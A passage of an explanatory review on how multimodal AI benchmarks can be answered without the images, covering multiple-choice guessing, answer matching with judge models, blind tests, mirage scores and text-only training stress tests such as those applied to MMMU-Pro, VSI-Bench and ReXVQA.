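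One cause is how models split text into chunks, called tokens. Some models turn "(A" into a single token, so the answer letter never appears on its own. Gemma-3 always keeps the letter separate, and its scores varied least. Newer models are affected too, though far less than LLaVA-OV was. On V\*Bench, which tests small details in pictures, GPT-5.2-mini's scores ranged from 67.61% to 71.81%, enough to reverse the order of two close competitors.

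### Three changes in MMMU-Pro

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made several fixes in a new version of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures. Most of the questions in MMMU have four answer options.

Yue and colleagues first removed questions that language models could answer without the picture. They ran four models on every question ten times and counted a question as answerable for a model if the model got it right more than five times. They dropped any question that at least three of the four could answer, then drew 1,800 from the rest.

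Next they raised the number of options to up to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new distractors, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them in two rounds. The reviewers also discarded 70 questions with no clear connection to their picture, which left 1,730. Finally, annotators made a second version of each question by taking a photo or screenshot of it on a screen, so the model receives the question, the options and the original picture as a single image.

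| Score (%) | Original MMMU | After filtering, 4 options | Up to 10 options | Question inside the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

Yue and colleagues interpret the drop in scores from four options to ten as a sign of less guessing. The correction formula suggests that this explains about half of GPT-4o's drop. Its 64.7% with four options corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers, which should give 59.0% with ten options, where random guessing scores 12.8%. It scored 54.0%. Fewer lucky guesses would therefore account for about 5.7 of the 10.7 points lost, and the other 5 probably come from distractors that attracted the model or were harder to rule out.

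Misreading the text does not fully explain the fall in the last column. LLaVA-OneVision-72B could copy out the question and options with 87.8% accuracy, yet it lost 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to write out the text before answering made almost no difference (49.7% against 49.4%). Yue and colleagues think models struggle to combine reading with reasoning about the rest of the image. People might also find the new version harder, but no experts took it. The human scores are estimates based on experts' answers to the original questions.

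Adding options may even have introduced new clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question or the picture, much as Jabri and colleagues had done. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro. Some of that score could reflect memorization, because they pooled the ordinary and photographed versions, which contain the same questions, and one version of a question may have been in the training data while the other was in the test data.

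Chandak and colleagues found a similar pattern on text benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, the small model scored 39% from the options alone. On MMLU-Pro, where extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo raised the number of options to ten, it scored 41%, even though the chance score fell from 25% to 10%. The researchers suspect that distractors written by language models are easier to tell apart from real answers.

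### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should drop the answer options wherever possible and use answer matching, in which the model under test receives only the question and a judge model checks its answer against the reference. LAVE had scored answers to visual questions in much the same way two years earlier, but Chandak and colleagues compared the method directly with multiple choice.

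The first comparison used MATH, a set of competition math problems whose answers a program can check by rule. It measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| How the answers were marked | Agreement with the rule-based program |
|---|---|
| Matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
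| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Having the reference answer mattered far more than the judge's size. A very small model with the reference answer did much better than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 without it. Multiple choice agreed poorly, and 85% of the disagreements came from models picking the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options.

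For questions answered in words, people marked 800 responses on each of two text benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that mark by matching a response to a reference answer agreed with a human marker about as well as a second person did. The people also compared each response with the reference answer, so this agreement shows that the models apply the reference as a person would, but not whether the reference is right.

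The format also affected which models looked best. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B dropped considerably in the ranking when they had to write their own answers, while several of OpenAI's models rose. GPQA-Diamond had looked nearly solved as a multiple-choice test, but the best score with open answers was about 60%.

Using a judge model to match open answers to a reference cost no more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one. The savings from shorter open answers covered the cost of the judge model.

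The main drawback is that many questions don't work without their options. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions by keeping only those that were specific enough and had a single correct answer. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers at once.

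### Repeating the comparison with pictures and video

Several groups have since removed the options from visual questions. *DatBench* (2026), a collection of 33 datasets cleaned up by the company DatologyAI, used answer matching on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. The average score of 27 small models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. If all the questions had four options, lucky guesses would explain only about 7 points of the 37-point drop. For questions that can't be answered without the options, such as "Which of the following...", *DatBench* uses MMBench's rotation instead.

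The size of the drop varies widely by task. In *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, offering answer options raised the average score of 21 models by about 4 points on object detection and about 24 on classification. *Beyond Description* (2025), which covers human actions, found that the format mattered more for questions that require reasoning than for factual ones.

Some of the drop in scores when the options are removed comes from stricter marking rather than the loss of shortcuts. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about long videos, it scored 80.6% with options. Without them, one judge model accepted 22.6% of its answers and another accepted 30.2%. A separate model then picked the option closest to each free answer, and 73.9% of these picks were correct.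 So most of the rejected answers were closer to the right option than to any distractor, but too vague or incomplete for the judges to accept.

They also tested when the options help. AI agents searched each video without the options and saw them only when they had to answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of the agent's ordinary multiple-choice score. The options helped the agents choose an answer much more than they helped them find the relevant part of the video.

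Answer options can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *V-FAT* (2026) uses questions in which the text or common knowledge suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. Models gave the answer supported by the picture 59.0% of the time with options and 49.5% without them. But they also gave the misleading answer more often with options (31.9% against 17.1%). In the open format, about a third of the answers matched neither the picture nor the misleading suggestion.

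There is less evidence on whether the format changes how models rank. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the rankings from the two formats using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K (high-resolution pictures) and 0.09 on A-OKVQA (general knowledge). In *PathOPEN* (2026), a benchmark of microscope images of tissue, the model Patho-R1 came first on multiple choice and fifth on open answers. The first study ranked only seven models and the second only six, so a few close scores could account for much of the change. *PathOPEN* also scored open answers by counting shared words, which is a poor measure of whether an answer is right.

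Researchers have also tried answer matching on visual questions, and scores drop there too when the options are removed. These studies check the matching against human judgment less than Chandak and colleagues did. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically validate their judge. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), where options raised scores by 25 to 60 points, two judge models agreed on 96.6% of the answers, but two models can share mistakes. The best evidence for answer matching on visual questions is still the comparison with human marks in *CUS-QA*, which had no multiple-choice version.

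### When multiple choice is the better format

The strongest argument for multiple choice is that anyone can repeat the marking and get the same result. With open answers, the score can depend on the judge. When Piercy and colleagues gave the same answers to two judges, the share marked correct differed by up to 11.9 points. Chandak and colleagues themselves suggest reporting a multiple-choice score next to the matching score, because a model that does well only on matching may be exploiting the matcher's errors.

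Even so, marking letters takes some care. On QBench-Video with the videos removed, one model's responses scored 17.3% with the official marking program and 50.8% with a more flexible one. The scores differed because 562 of the 868 responses were letters in brackets, which the official program did not accept. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with models that wrote out the answer instead of its letter, so they used GPT-4 to match these responses to an option. GPT-4's choices matched people's in 91.5% of the hard cases.

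Multiple choice is also useful when people would word the answer in many different ways. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) turned open questions from three datasets into multiple choice and compared the rankings of models with those obtained when a judge model marked the open answers. The correlations were 0.85 on VQA v2, 0.71 on OK-VQA, which needs outside knowledge, and 0.97 on VizWiz, which has questions from blind people. Marking the open answers by rule gave correlations of only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00. Well-made options may therefore be better than exact matching when a designer can't use a judge model.

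Multiple-choice options can also make a contested question answerable. The ten workers who explained the woman's blurry head in ten different ways could probably have agreed on the best of four options. But the designer then chooses which explanations to consider, and a model can't give a good explanation that isn't listed.

Multiple-choice scoring also misses partial knowledge. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which tests spatial understanding of video, gave GPT-5.4 the same 200 questions in both formats. The model scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without. Yet for 37% of the questions it got wrong with options, its free answer was partly or fully correct.

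### Numerical answers

Questions with numeric answers are a useful compromise between the two formats. They offer no options to eliminate, and a program can score them without a judge model. The designer still has to decide how much error to allow. In *ReactBench* (2026), models gave the exact count of objects in crowded pictures 23.8% of the time, but scored 50.9% when an answer only had to fall within an interval.

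A wider interval makes guessing easier. If the correct counts are spread evenly from 1 to 20 and the program accepts anything within two, a model that always answers "10" scores 25%, the same as random guessing on four options. Real counts are usually less evenly spread. About a quarter of the numerical answers in the VQA dataset are "2", so always answering "2" does about as well with no tolerance.

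## What is left of the score when the picture is removed

A model can guess well even without answer options, as "yellow" for the banana shows. A blind test measures how many points such guesses earn on a benchmark. The vision-blind gap, the score with the pictures minus the blind score, measures how many points the pictures add.

### People and early networks on the VQA dataset

For the VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues asked three workers to answer each question without seeing the picture. On questions about photographs, these workers scored 40.81%, about half the 83.30% scored by people who saw the picture. On a sample of 3,000 questions, people who read a caption instead of seeing the photograph scored 57.47%.

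The table compares people with the neural networks that Agrawal and colleagues built in 2015. All the scores are for open-ended questions about photographs. The people and the networks answered slightly different parts of the test data.

| Score (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People, question and caption | 57.47 | 78.97 | 39.68 | 44.41 |
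| People, question and picture | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |
| Always answering "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Simpler network, question only | 48.76 | 78.20 | 35.68 | 26.59 |
| Best network, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Best network, question and picture | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |

A caption recovers about 17 of the 42 points that people lose without the picture. The remaining 26 or so depend on details that the caption leaves out.

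Without the picture, people did well only on yes/no questions, and even on those they would have scored slightly higher by always answering "yes". An answer gets full marks if at least three workers gave it, so "yes" also earns credit on many questions where most workers said "no".

The networks' guesses were more accurate than people's. The simpler question-only network beat the blind workers by 8 points, although it contained far less knowledge about the world. It had learned from hundreds of thousands of training questions which answers workers tend to give, while the blind workers relied on common sense. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from statistical shortcuts rather than knowledge shortcuts.

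The picture added only about 7 points to the best network's score. Nearly all the gain was on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number. On "how many" questions, a network with the picture scored lower (40.33%) than one without it (43.78%). People's score on these questions rose from 30.45% to 86.32% when they saw the picture. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the networks received only a summary of the whole scene, which can help identify a sport but not count objects.

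A small gap between a model's scores with and without the pictures can mean that the questions are easy to guess, that the model makes poor use of the pictures, or both. Human scores help to separate these explanations. People scored 42 points higher when they could see the same photographs, so the photographs contained much useful information that the network missed.

### Leading models without pictures

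*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks with the pictures and video removed. The benchmarks covered college subjects, videos, radiology, microscopy and general medicine. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal scores. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

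The prompts were the same as in the normal test, with no warning that the picture was missing. They still mentioned the picture, named the benchmark and, for multiple-choice questions, required the model to choose one option.

Models often fail to notice that a picture is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures that don't exist, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" On average, the models confidently described a picture more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When asked to name the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the prompt told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them described nonexistent pictures 90 to 100% of the time. A detailed description in a model's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model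 used the picture.

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each model answered correctly without pictures, for three of the models and three of the benchmarks. The table converts these counts to percentages.

| Blind score / normal score (%) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
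| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest normal score and the lowest blind score on all three benchmarks, so a better model does not always score higher without the picture. These scores do not show whether Gemini 3 Pro guessed worse or declined to answer more often.

The counts also conflict with one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims, that for every model and benchmark the blind score was larger than the number of points the pictures added. But for Gemini 3 Pro, the pictures added 39.9 points to a blind score of 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and 36.7 points to a blind score of 32.1% on MicroVQA.

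Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro by removing questions that several language models from 2024 could answer without the picture. The newer models still answered nearly half of the remaining questions correctly without it.

### Telling a model to guess

The wording of a blind test affects its result. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions again, this time telling it that "the image has been removed for this question" and asking for a best guess with a reason. Its score fell on all three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.1 did better when the image was removed without notice in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

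Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question, whereas a model that behaves as if it had a picture also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. That is possible, but they compared the two prompts on only one model, and the new prompt also asked for a written reason. Even if they are wrong about the cause, a designer who looks for guessable questions by telling a model to guess will probably miss some.

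Gemini 3 Pro's blind scores on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the dataset the questions came from. General medical knowledge can't easily explain the rise, because the name adds no medical information. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models have learned the patterns of these datasets in training, partly from leaked test questions. If so, some of the blind score comes from contamination.

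### Correcting the mirage score for chance

Asadi and colleagues summarise their results with a mirage score:

mirage score = blind accuracy / normal accuracy × 100%

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as if they were answers found in the text. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions with the pictures and guesses at random without them. Its blind accuracy is 25%, so its mirage score is 25 / 80 = 31%, even though it got nothing from the text. If it also scored 80% on yes/no questions with the pictures, its mirage score there would be 50 / 80 = 62.5%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists entirely of yes/no questions in the version tested, so random guessing scores 50% on average and the pictures can add at most 50 points to that.

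The mirage score is also high for models that do badly both with and without the pictures. A model that scores 30% with the pictures and 25% without them has a mirage score of 83%, but on four-option questions it could be guessing nearly all the time in both cases.

The correction for guessing used earlier for multiple choice solves most of this problem. If *b* is the blind score, *n* the normal score and *c* the chance score, applying the correction to both scores and dividing gives

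corrected share kept = (*b* − *c*) / (*n* − *c*)

The random guesser now gets 0%, as it should.

For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, *b* is 829 / 1,730 = 47.9% and *n* is 76.0%, so the uncorrected mirage score is 63%. The correction depends on the number of options per question, which is not entirely clear. Asadi and colleagues say MMMU-Pro has four. Yue and colleagues released the same 1,730 questions with four options, with up to ten options, and as screenshots. Their official score is the average of the scores on the ten-option and screenshot versions.

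With four options in both tests, the chance score is 24.9%, and GPT-5.1 kept (47.9 − 24.9) / (76.0 − 24.9) = 45% of its score above chance when the picture was removed. With ten options in both, the chance score is 12.8%, and it kept 56%.

The normal and blind tests may also have used different versions of the benchmark. All three models' normal scores in the table match the MMMU-Pro scores that Google DeepMind published when it introduced Gemini 3 Pro. If those are official scores and the blind test used four options, each score needs its own correction for chance, and the share that GPT-5.1 kept falls to about 42%. Under any of these assumptions, GPT-5.1 kept roughly half of its score above chance, which is still a lot for a benchmark meant to require pictures.

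Ratios were also high in 2015, when the best network kept 87% of its score on the VQA dataset without the picture (50.39 / 57.75). People kept 49% of theirs. The ratios come from different benchmarks, so comparing them can't show whether models have come to depend more or less on pictures.

### Taking away the question instead

Some questions are also easy to answer from the picture and the options alone. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) tested 23 benchmarks for this, using the majority vote of three open models from 2024. They replaced either the picture or the question with one from elsewhere in the benchmark and measured how much of the score remained. They replaced both to get a random baseline.

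One reason to replace the picture with an unrelated one, rather than remove it, is that a blank picture is unlike anything a model normally receives and may make it behave unpredictably. But an unrelated picture can also distort the result, since it may happen to suggest one of the wrong options.

When questions are paired with the wrong pictures, the models still beat the random baseline by about 35 points on AI2D (school science diagrams) and by about 12 points on ChartQA (charts) and TextVQA (text in photographs). In one example, a model correctly answered a question about the layers of the Earth although the picture showed a brain.

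The models beat the random baseline by 41% on MMBench when given the right picture but the wrong question. Madaan and colleagues found the same weakness in several other benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, and concluded that efforts to remove text shortcuts had unintentionally led models to answer more often from the picture alone.

This could easily happen if a designer adds distractors that suit the question but name things that aren't in the picture, because a model can rule them out without reading the question. In 2017, Chao and colleagues warned that distractors should also seem plausible to someone who sees only the picture. However, Madaan and colleagues mainly compare benchmarks with different pictures and questions, so their results do not show that the fixes caused the increase.

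Only four of the 23 benchmarks mostly required both the picture and the question. Two of them, POPE and MME, include several yes/no questions about the same picture, some answered "yes" and others "no", so the picture alone doesn't determine the answer. Even among these four, some groups of questions were guessable. Without the right picture, the models scored barely above chance overall on the questions built from COCO photographs, but did much better on those about the relative positions of objects.

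Larger and newer models did not solve the problem. On MMMU, the largest of the three models scored higher on the normal test, but also with only the right picture or only the right question. Newer Qwen models improved on MMBench by about ten percent, and their picture-only scores rose as well.

Designers can check for shortcuts while they are still writing the questions. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) did this for PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture. They rewrote or dropped questions that models could answer without the picture. They also gave models the picture and the options without the question, and reviewed any item that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. They repaired these items by writing better distractors, adding options, or making the question open-ended.

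### When video lowers the score

Adding the visual input lowers the score on some benchmarks. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions about videos of traffic accidents. The table gives the average scores on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Chance score (%) | Blind score (%) | Score with video (%) | Vision-blind gap (points) |
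|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.0 | 53.25 | 48.64 | −4.6 |
| AccidentBench | 25.2 | 29.97 | 33.05 | 3.1 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.0 | 30.89 | 42.71 | 11.8 |
| VRU-Accident | 25.0 | 46.91 | 62.61 | 15.7 |

On MM-AU, all four models scored higher without the video than with it. InternVL 3.5 had the largest gap, scoring 60.33% without the video and 50.88% with it. Qwen 2.5 14B, a language model that cannot process video, scored 51.45%, higher than any of the four models did with the video.

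The models normally received 16 frames per video, which might be too few to show what happened. To check this, Korkut and colleagues gave one model 8, then 64, then 256 frames per video, but its accuracy fell with each increase.

They trace much of the problem to repetitive answers. One stock phrase about the cause of an accident is the correct answer 234 times in MM-AU, so a model that favours familiar phrases will often be right without using the video. Adding the video probably lowers the score because it leads the model away from the stock answer without helping it find a better one. The questions are therefore too easy to guess, and the models are also poor at understanding the videos.

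VRU-Accident has the largest gap between scores with and without the video, but its blind score is still 22 points above chance, so models can earn many marks without using the video. The gap alone doesn't show this, so designers should report the blind score and the chance score with it.

### Clues in medical questions

Medical questions often describe the patient, which gives a model more information than the wording of a typical visual question. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on six medical benchmarks with 7,706 questions, averaging the scores of 13 open-model configurations.

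| What the model received | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Picture, question and options | 62.63 |
| Question and options | 53.96 |
| Picture and options | 43.84 |
| Options only | 29.71 |

Removing the picture lowered scores on these benchmarks by about 9 points, while removing the question lowered them by about 19, so the scores depended more on the question than on the picture.

Some of the clues were in the answer options. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 edit the options to remove this difference, while keeping the question, the picture and the right answer, accuracy fell by 6.58 points. It fell by 4.77 points on questions where only the correct option had a certain kind of detail, such as a location or direction, and by 3.50 points on questions where words such as "always" and "never" made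 distractors implausible.

Editing can also make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the clue. Wang and colleagues found that, after the edits for length, the models chose the edited distractors 9.47 points more often and the unedited ones 2.87 points less often. This suggests that the edits did more than cause general confusion, although the new wording may simply have made those distractors more tempting.

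Wang and colleagues then selected and repaired 1,000 questions to create a new benchmark, also called MedQA-MM. Without the pictures, the models scored only 5.21% on it, whereas random guessing would score about 20% because most of the source questions have five options. A score so far below chance suggests that the selection favoured questions on which models without the picture choose a tempting wrong answer, so the score doesn't measure how little the text reveals.

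The scores with pictures were low too. Models scored 26.59% with the picture, question and options, and 28.47% with the picture and options but no question. The team classified 70 errors by main cause and attributed 29 to faults in the question or data. The new benchmark's answers are much harder to guess, but some of its difficulty may come from bad questions rather than from the pictures.

### Looking at each question separately

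An average blind score doesn't show which questions need the picture. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked people to help sort 3,000 questions, 1,000 each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. The researchers kept only questions that at least two of three people could answer when shown everything. Five people then tried to answer each question from the picture and options alone, and five from the question and options alone. If at least three of the five succeeded, the researchers counted that input as sufficient.

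This gives four types of question, each with an example:

- **Either input is enough.** The question asks for the capital of Wyoming, and the picture is a map with Wyoming highlighted. The four options are cities.
- **The text is enough.** The question asks for the color of a sidewalk, and gray is the obvious guess.
- **The picture is enough.** The question asks which property an object has, and the picture shows a brightly colored kite. The options are "colorful" and "sticky".
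- **Both are necessary.** The question asks for the color of the chair next to the blue couch, in a room with several colored objects.

The majority rule does not remove lucky guesses. If all five people guess at random on a question with four options, at least three of them will be right about 10% of the time. With two options, as in the kite example, this happens half the time. So some questions that need both inputs probably ended up in the other groups.

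Zhang and colleagues used these labels to check whether model scores can identify a question's type. They tested 14 models on each question with both inputs, with one input, and with only the options. A simple comparison of the scores matched the human labels for 41.5% of the questions, compared with 25% expected from random labels.

Their own method, SRCoD, matched 61.3%. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that separates the ability of the test-takers from the properties of the question. The method estimates the chance of a correct answer from the options alone (*p*₀), with the picture added (*p*ᵥ), with the question added (*p*ₜ), and with both (*p*ᵥₜ). It then calculates a value for each type:

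- Either input: min(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ) − *p*₀
- Text: *p*ₜ − max(*p*ᵥ, *p*₀)
- Picture: *p*ᵥ − max(*p*ₜ, *p*₀)
- Both: *p*ᵥₜ − max(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ)

The highest value determines the label. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of answering correctly with either input alone and a 90% chance with both, the last value is 0.6, which is strong evidence that the question needs both. SRCoD also separately estimates, from the content of the question, how much the picture and the text each reveal about the answer, so that the result doesn't depend entirely on which models were tested.

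Even so, the method disagrees with people on nearly four questions in ten. Part of the reason may be that models and people know different things. Whether a question needs its picture depends partly on what the person or model answering it knows. For example, one MMMU question asks which chemical pathway produces oxaloacetate, and anyone who remembers enough biochemistry can answer it without the picture.

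### What a blind test cannot settle

A model that can answer a question correctly without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. Given the map of Wyoming, a model might read the name in the question, recognise the highlighted state, or do both. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 correctly answered about 48 questions in 100 without pictures and 76 with them. Apart from random variation between runs, it must have needed the pictures for at least 28 of those 76 correct answers, and they may have helped with many of the others.

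Refusals are a separate problem because the marking program counts them as errors, even though asking for the missing picture is the sensible response. Suppose two models could each guess half of the answers correctly, but one refuses to guess on most questions. Its blind score will be much lower, so it will seem to depend more on pictures even though it could guess just as well. The prompts that Asadi and colleagues used reduce this effect by requiring an answer. Reporting the number of refusals separately would help to identify the remaining effect.

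Using prior knowledge is also often appropriate. Wang and colleagues point out that a patient's age or sex may be necessary for a diagnosis, and doctors are expected to consider it when they read a scan. A high blind score on such questions is a problem if someone presents the result as a measure of vision. It matters less if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can reach the right diagnosis from all the available information.

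A blind score combines guesses from several sources. A model's guess may come from the usual color of a sidewalk, a stock answer that one benchmark repeats, or a leaked question in its training data. Only the first would help it with new pictures. A researcher can find out how much a single benchmark's patterns contribute by training a model on that benchmark's questions and answers without the pictures, as Asadi and colleagues did with a small language model and a set of chest X-ray questions.

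## Training a model on the questions alone

A blind test measures only what a model can already guess, so two benchmarks with similar blind scores can still differ in how much a model could learn from their wording. In a study by Brown and colleagues, the language model Qwen2-7B, working without pictures, scored 24.2% on MMStar, whose makers chose questions that seemed to need the picture, and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which asks about sizes, distances and directions in videos of rooms. The researchers then trained the model on the text of some questions from each benchmark and tested it on others. Its score rose by about 5 points on MMStar and nearly 14 on VSI-Bench.

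Agrawal and colleagues could train question-only networks in 2015 because the VQA dataset came with a large training set. Most benchmarks for vision-language models now have a test set but no training set, so Brown and colleagues propose that designers train a text-only model on the test set itself before releasing the benchmark.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Their procedure never marks a model on a question it has trained on:

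1. Split the benchmark's questions at random into five parts.
2. Train Qwen2-7B on four of the parts, using the questions, options and correct answers but no pictures.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Start again from the original model with a different part held back, until every question has a score.
5. Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before any training.

The score on a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gives to the correct option. A numerical answer earns partial credit for being close. Running all five rounds on the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench takes about 36 minutes on one high-end chip.

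The subtraction roughly separates knowledge shortcuts, which the untrained model can already use, from statistical shortcuts, which it picks up in training.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) | GPT-4o, blind and untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
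| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The gains are largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which build their questions from templates. Training on the questions alone barely raised accuracy on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered more than half of that benchmark's questions correctly without the picture. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge it acquired in pretraining. The stress test can't rule out that some of the questions were also in GPT-4o's training data.

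Small differences between the gains mean little. The MMMU figure changes from −0.7 to +5.4 if the model gets a mark whenever its first choice is right, and the CV-Bench figure varied between about 13 and 18 when the team repeated the procedure. A small gain is also only a lower limit, since a stronger model might learn more from the same text.

Some of the patterns are easy to see. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench, books are nearly always the nearer object, and a bookcase is the nearer object in 0 of 42 questions.

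Brown and colleagues also used a random forest to find less obvious patterns. This method combines many decision trees and shows which clues its predictions relied on. It scored 61.4% on VSI-Bench's object-size questions without the video, compared with 29.9% for a simple baseline that uses answer frequencies. Nearly all of its success came from the average size of that kind of object in the training parts. Dishwashers, for instance, measure about 90 cm on their longest side and hardly vary. A designer could replace questions about them with questions about ceiling lights, which vary a great deal in size.

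### Does the trained model know too much?

One objection is that the model was trained on the correct answers to four fifths of the test, unlike any fairly tested model. Its 42.7% on VSI-Bench therefore doesn't predict how any other model would score without the video. Brown and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a stress test for designers, not as ordinary model performance.

But a model can learn the same patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms and trained the vision-language model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9% to 44.7%. The gain with video is therefore weak evidence that the model had become much better at judging space.

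The objection is therefore weak when developers can get training data from the same source as the test, but stronger for hand-written benchmarks with no training set. It also partly applies to patterns that appear by chance in one test sample, because a model could exploit them only if it had seen the test questions.

In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the model LEO on SQA3D, a benchmark of questions about a three-dimensional scan of a room, posed from the position of someone standing in it. They trained LEO twice on the benchmark's training questions, once with the scans and once with only the text. It scored 52.2% with the scans and 50.6% without them. On ScanQA, a similar benchmark, the text-only version scored slightly higher (33.0% against 32.3%). SQA3D's designers had balanced how often each answer occurs,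 but a question such as "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?" still nearly always has the answer "TV".

Ma and colleagues then trained another model, Chat-Scene, with extra weight on the answers that a text-only version predicted poorly. Its score rose from 22.1% to 33.9% on questions filtered to remove guessable ones, but fell from 57.2% to 48.9% on SQA3D as a whole. The new version got 591 questions wrong that the old one had got right, and the text-only version had answered 413 of those correctly. A developer who looked only at the overall SQA3D score would have picked the old version, which apparently relied less on the scan.

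### A chest X-ray test without the X-rays

The most striking result of this kind comes from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. Google's medical model MedGemma scored 83.24% on the test. On a sample of 200 cases, it scored 83.84%, while three radiology residents (doctors still in specialist training) scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI surpassed expert readers.

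Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The language model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test beforehand.

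The way Pal and colleagues made the questions probably explains much of this. GPT-4o wrote the questions and all the options from the text of radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. The team checked the format and medical content, and for 200 questions they also checked the match with the image. None of these checks would catch a correct option that can be identified from its wording alone.

The residents had not studied 100,000 sample questions, so they had no chance to learn such habits. Their loss to a model that was not shown the images is not evidence of how well they read X-rays, and a high score on ReXVQA is weak evidence that a model can read them.

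### Clues in machine-written distractors

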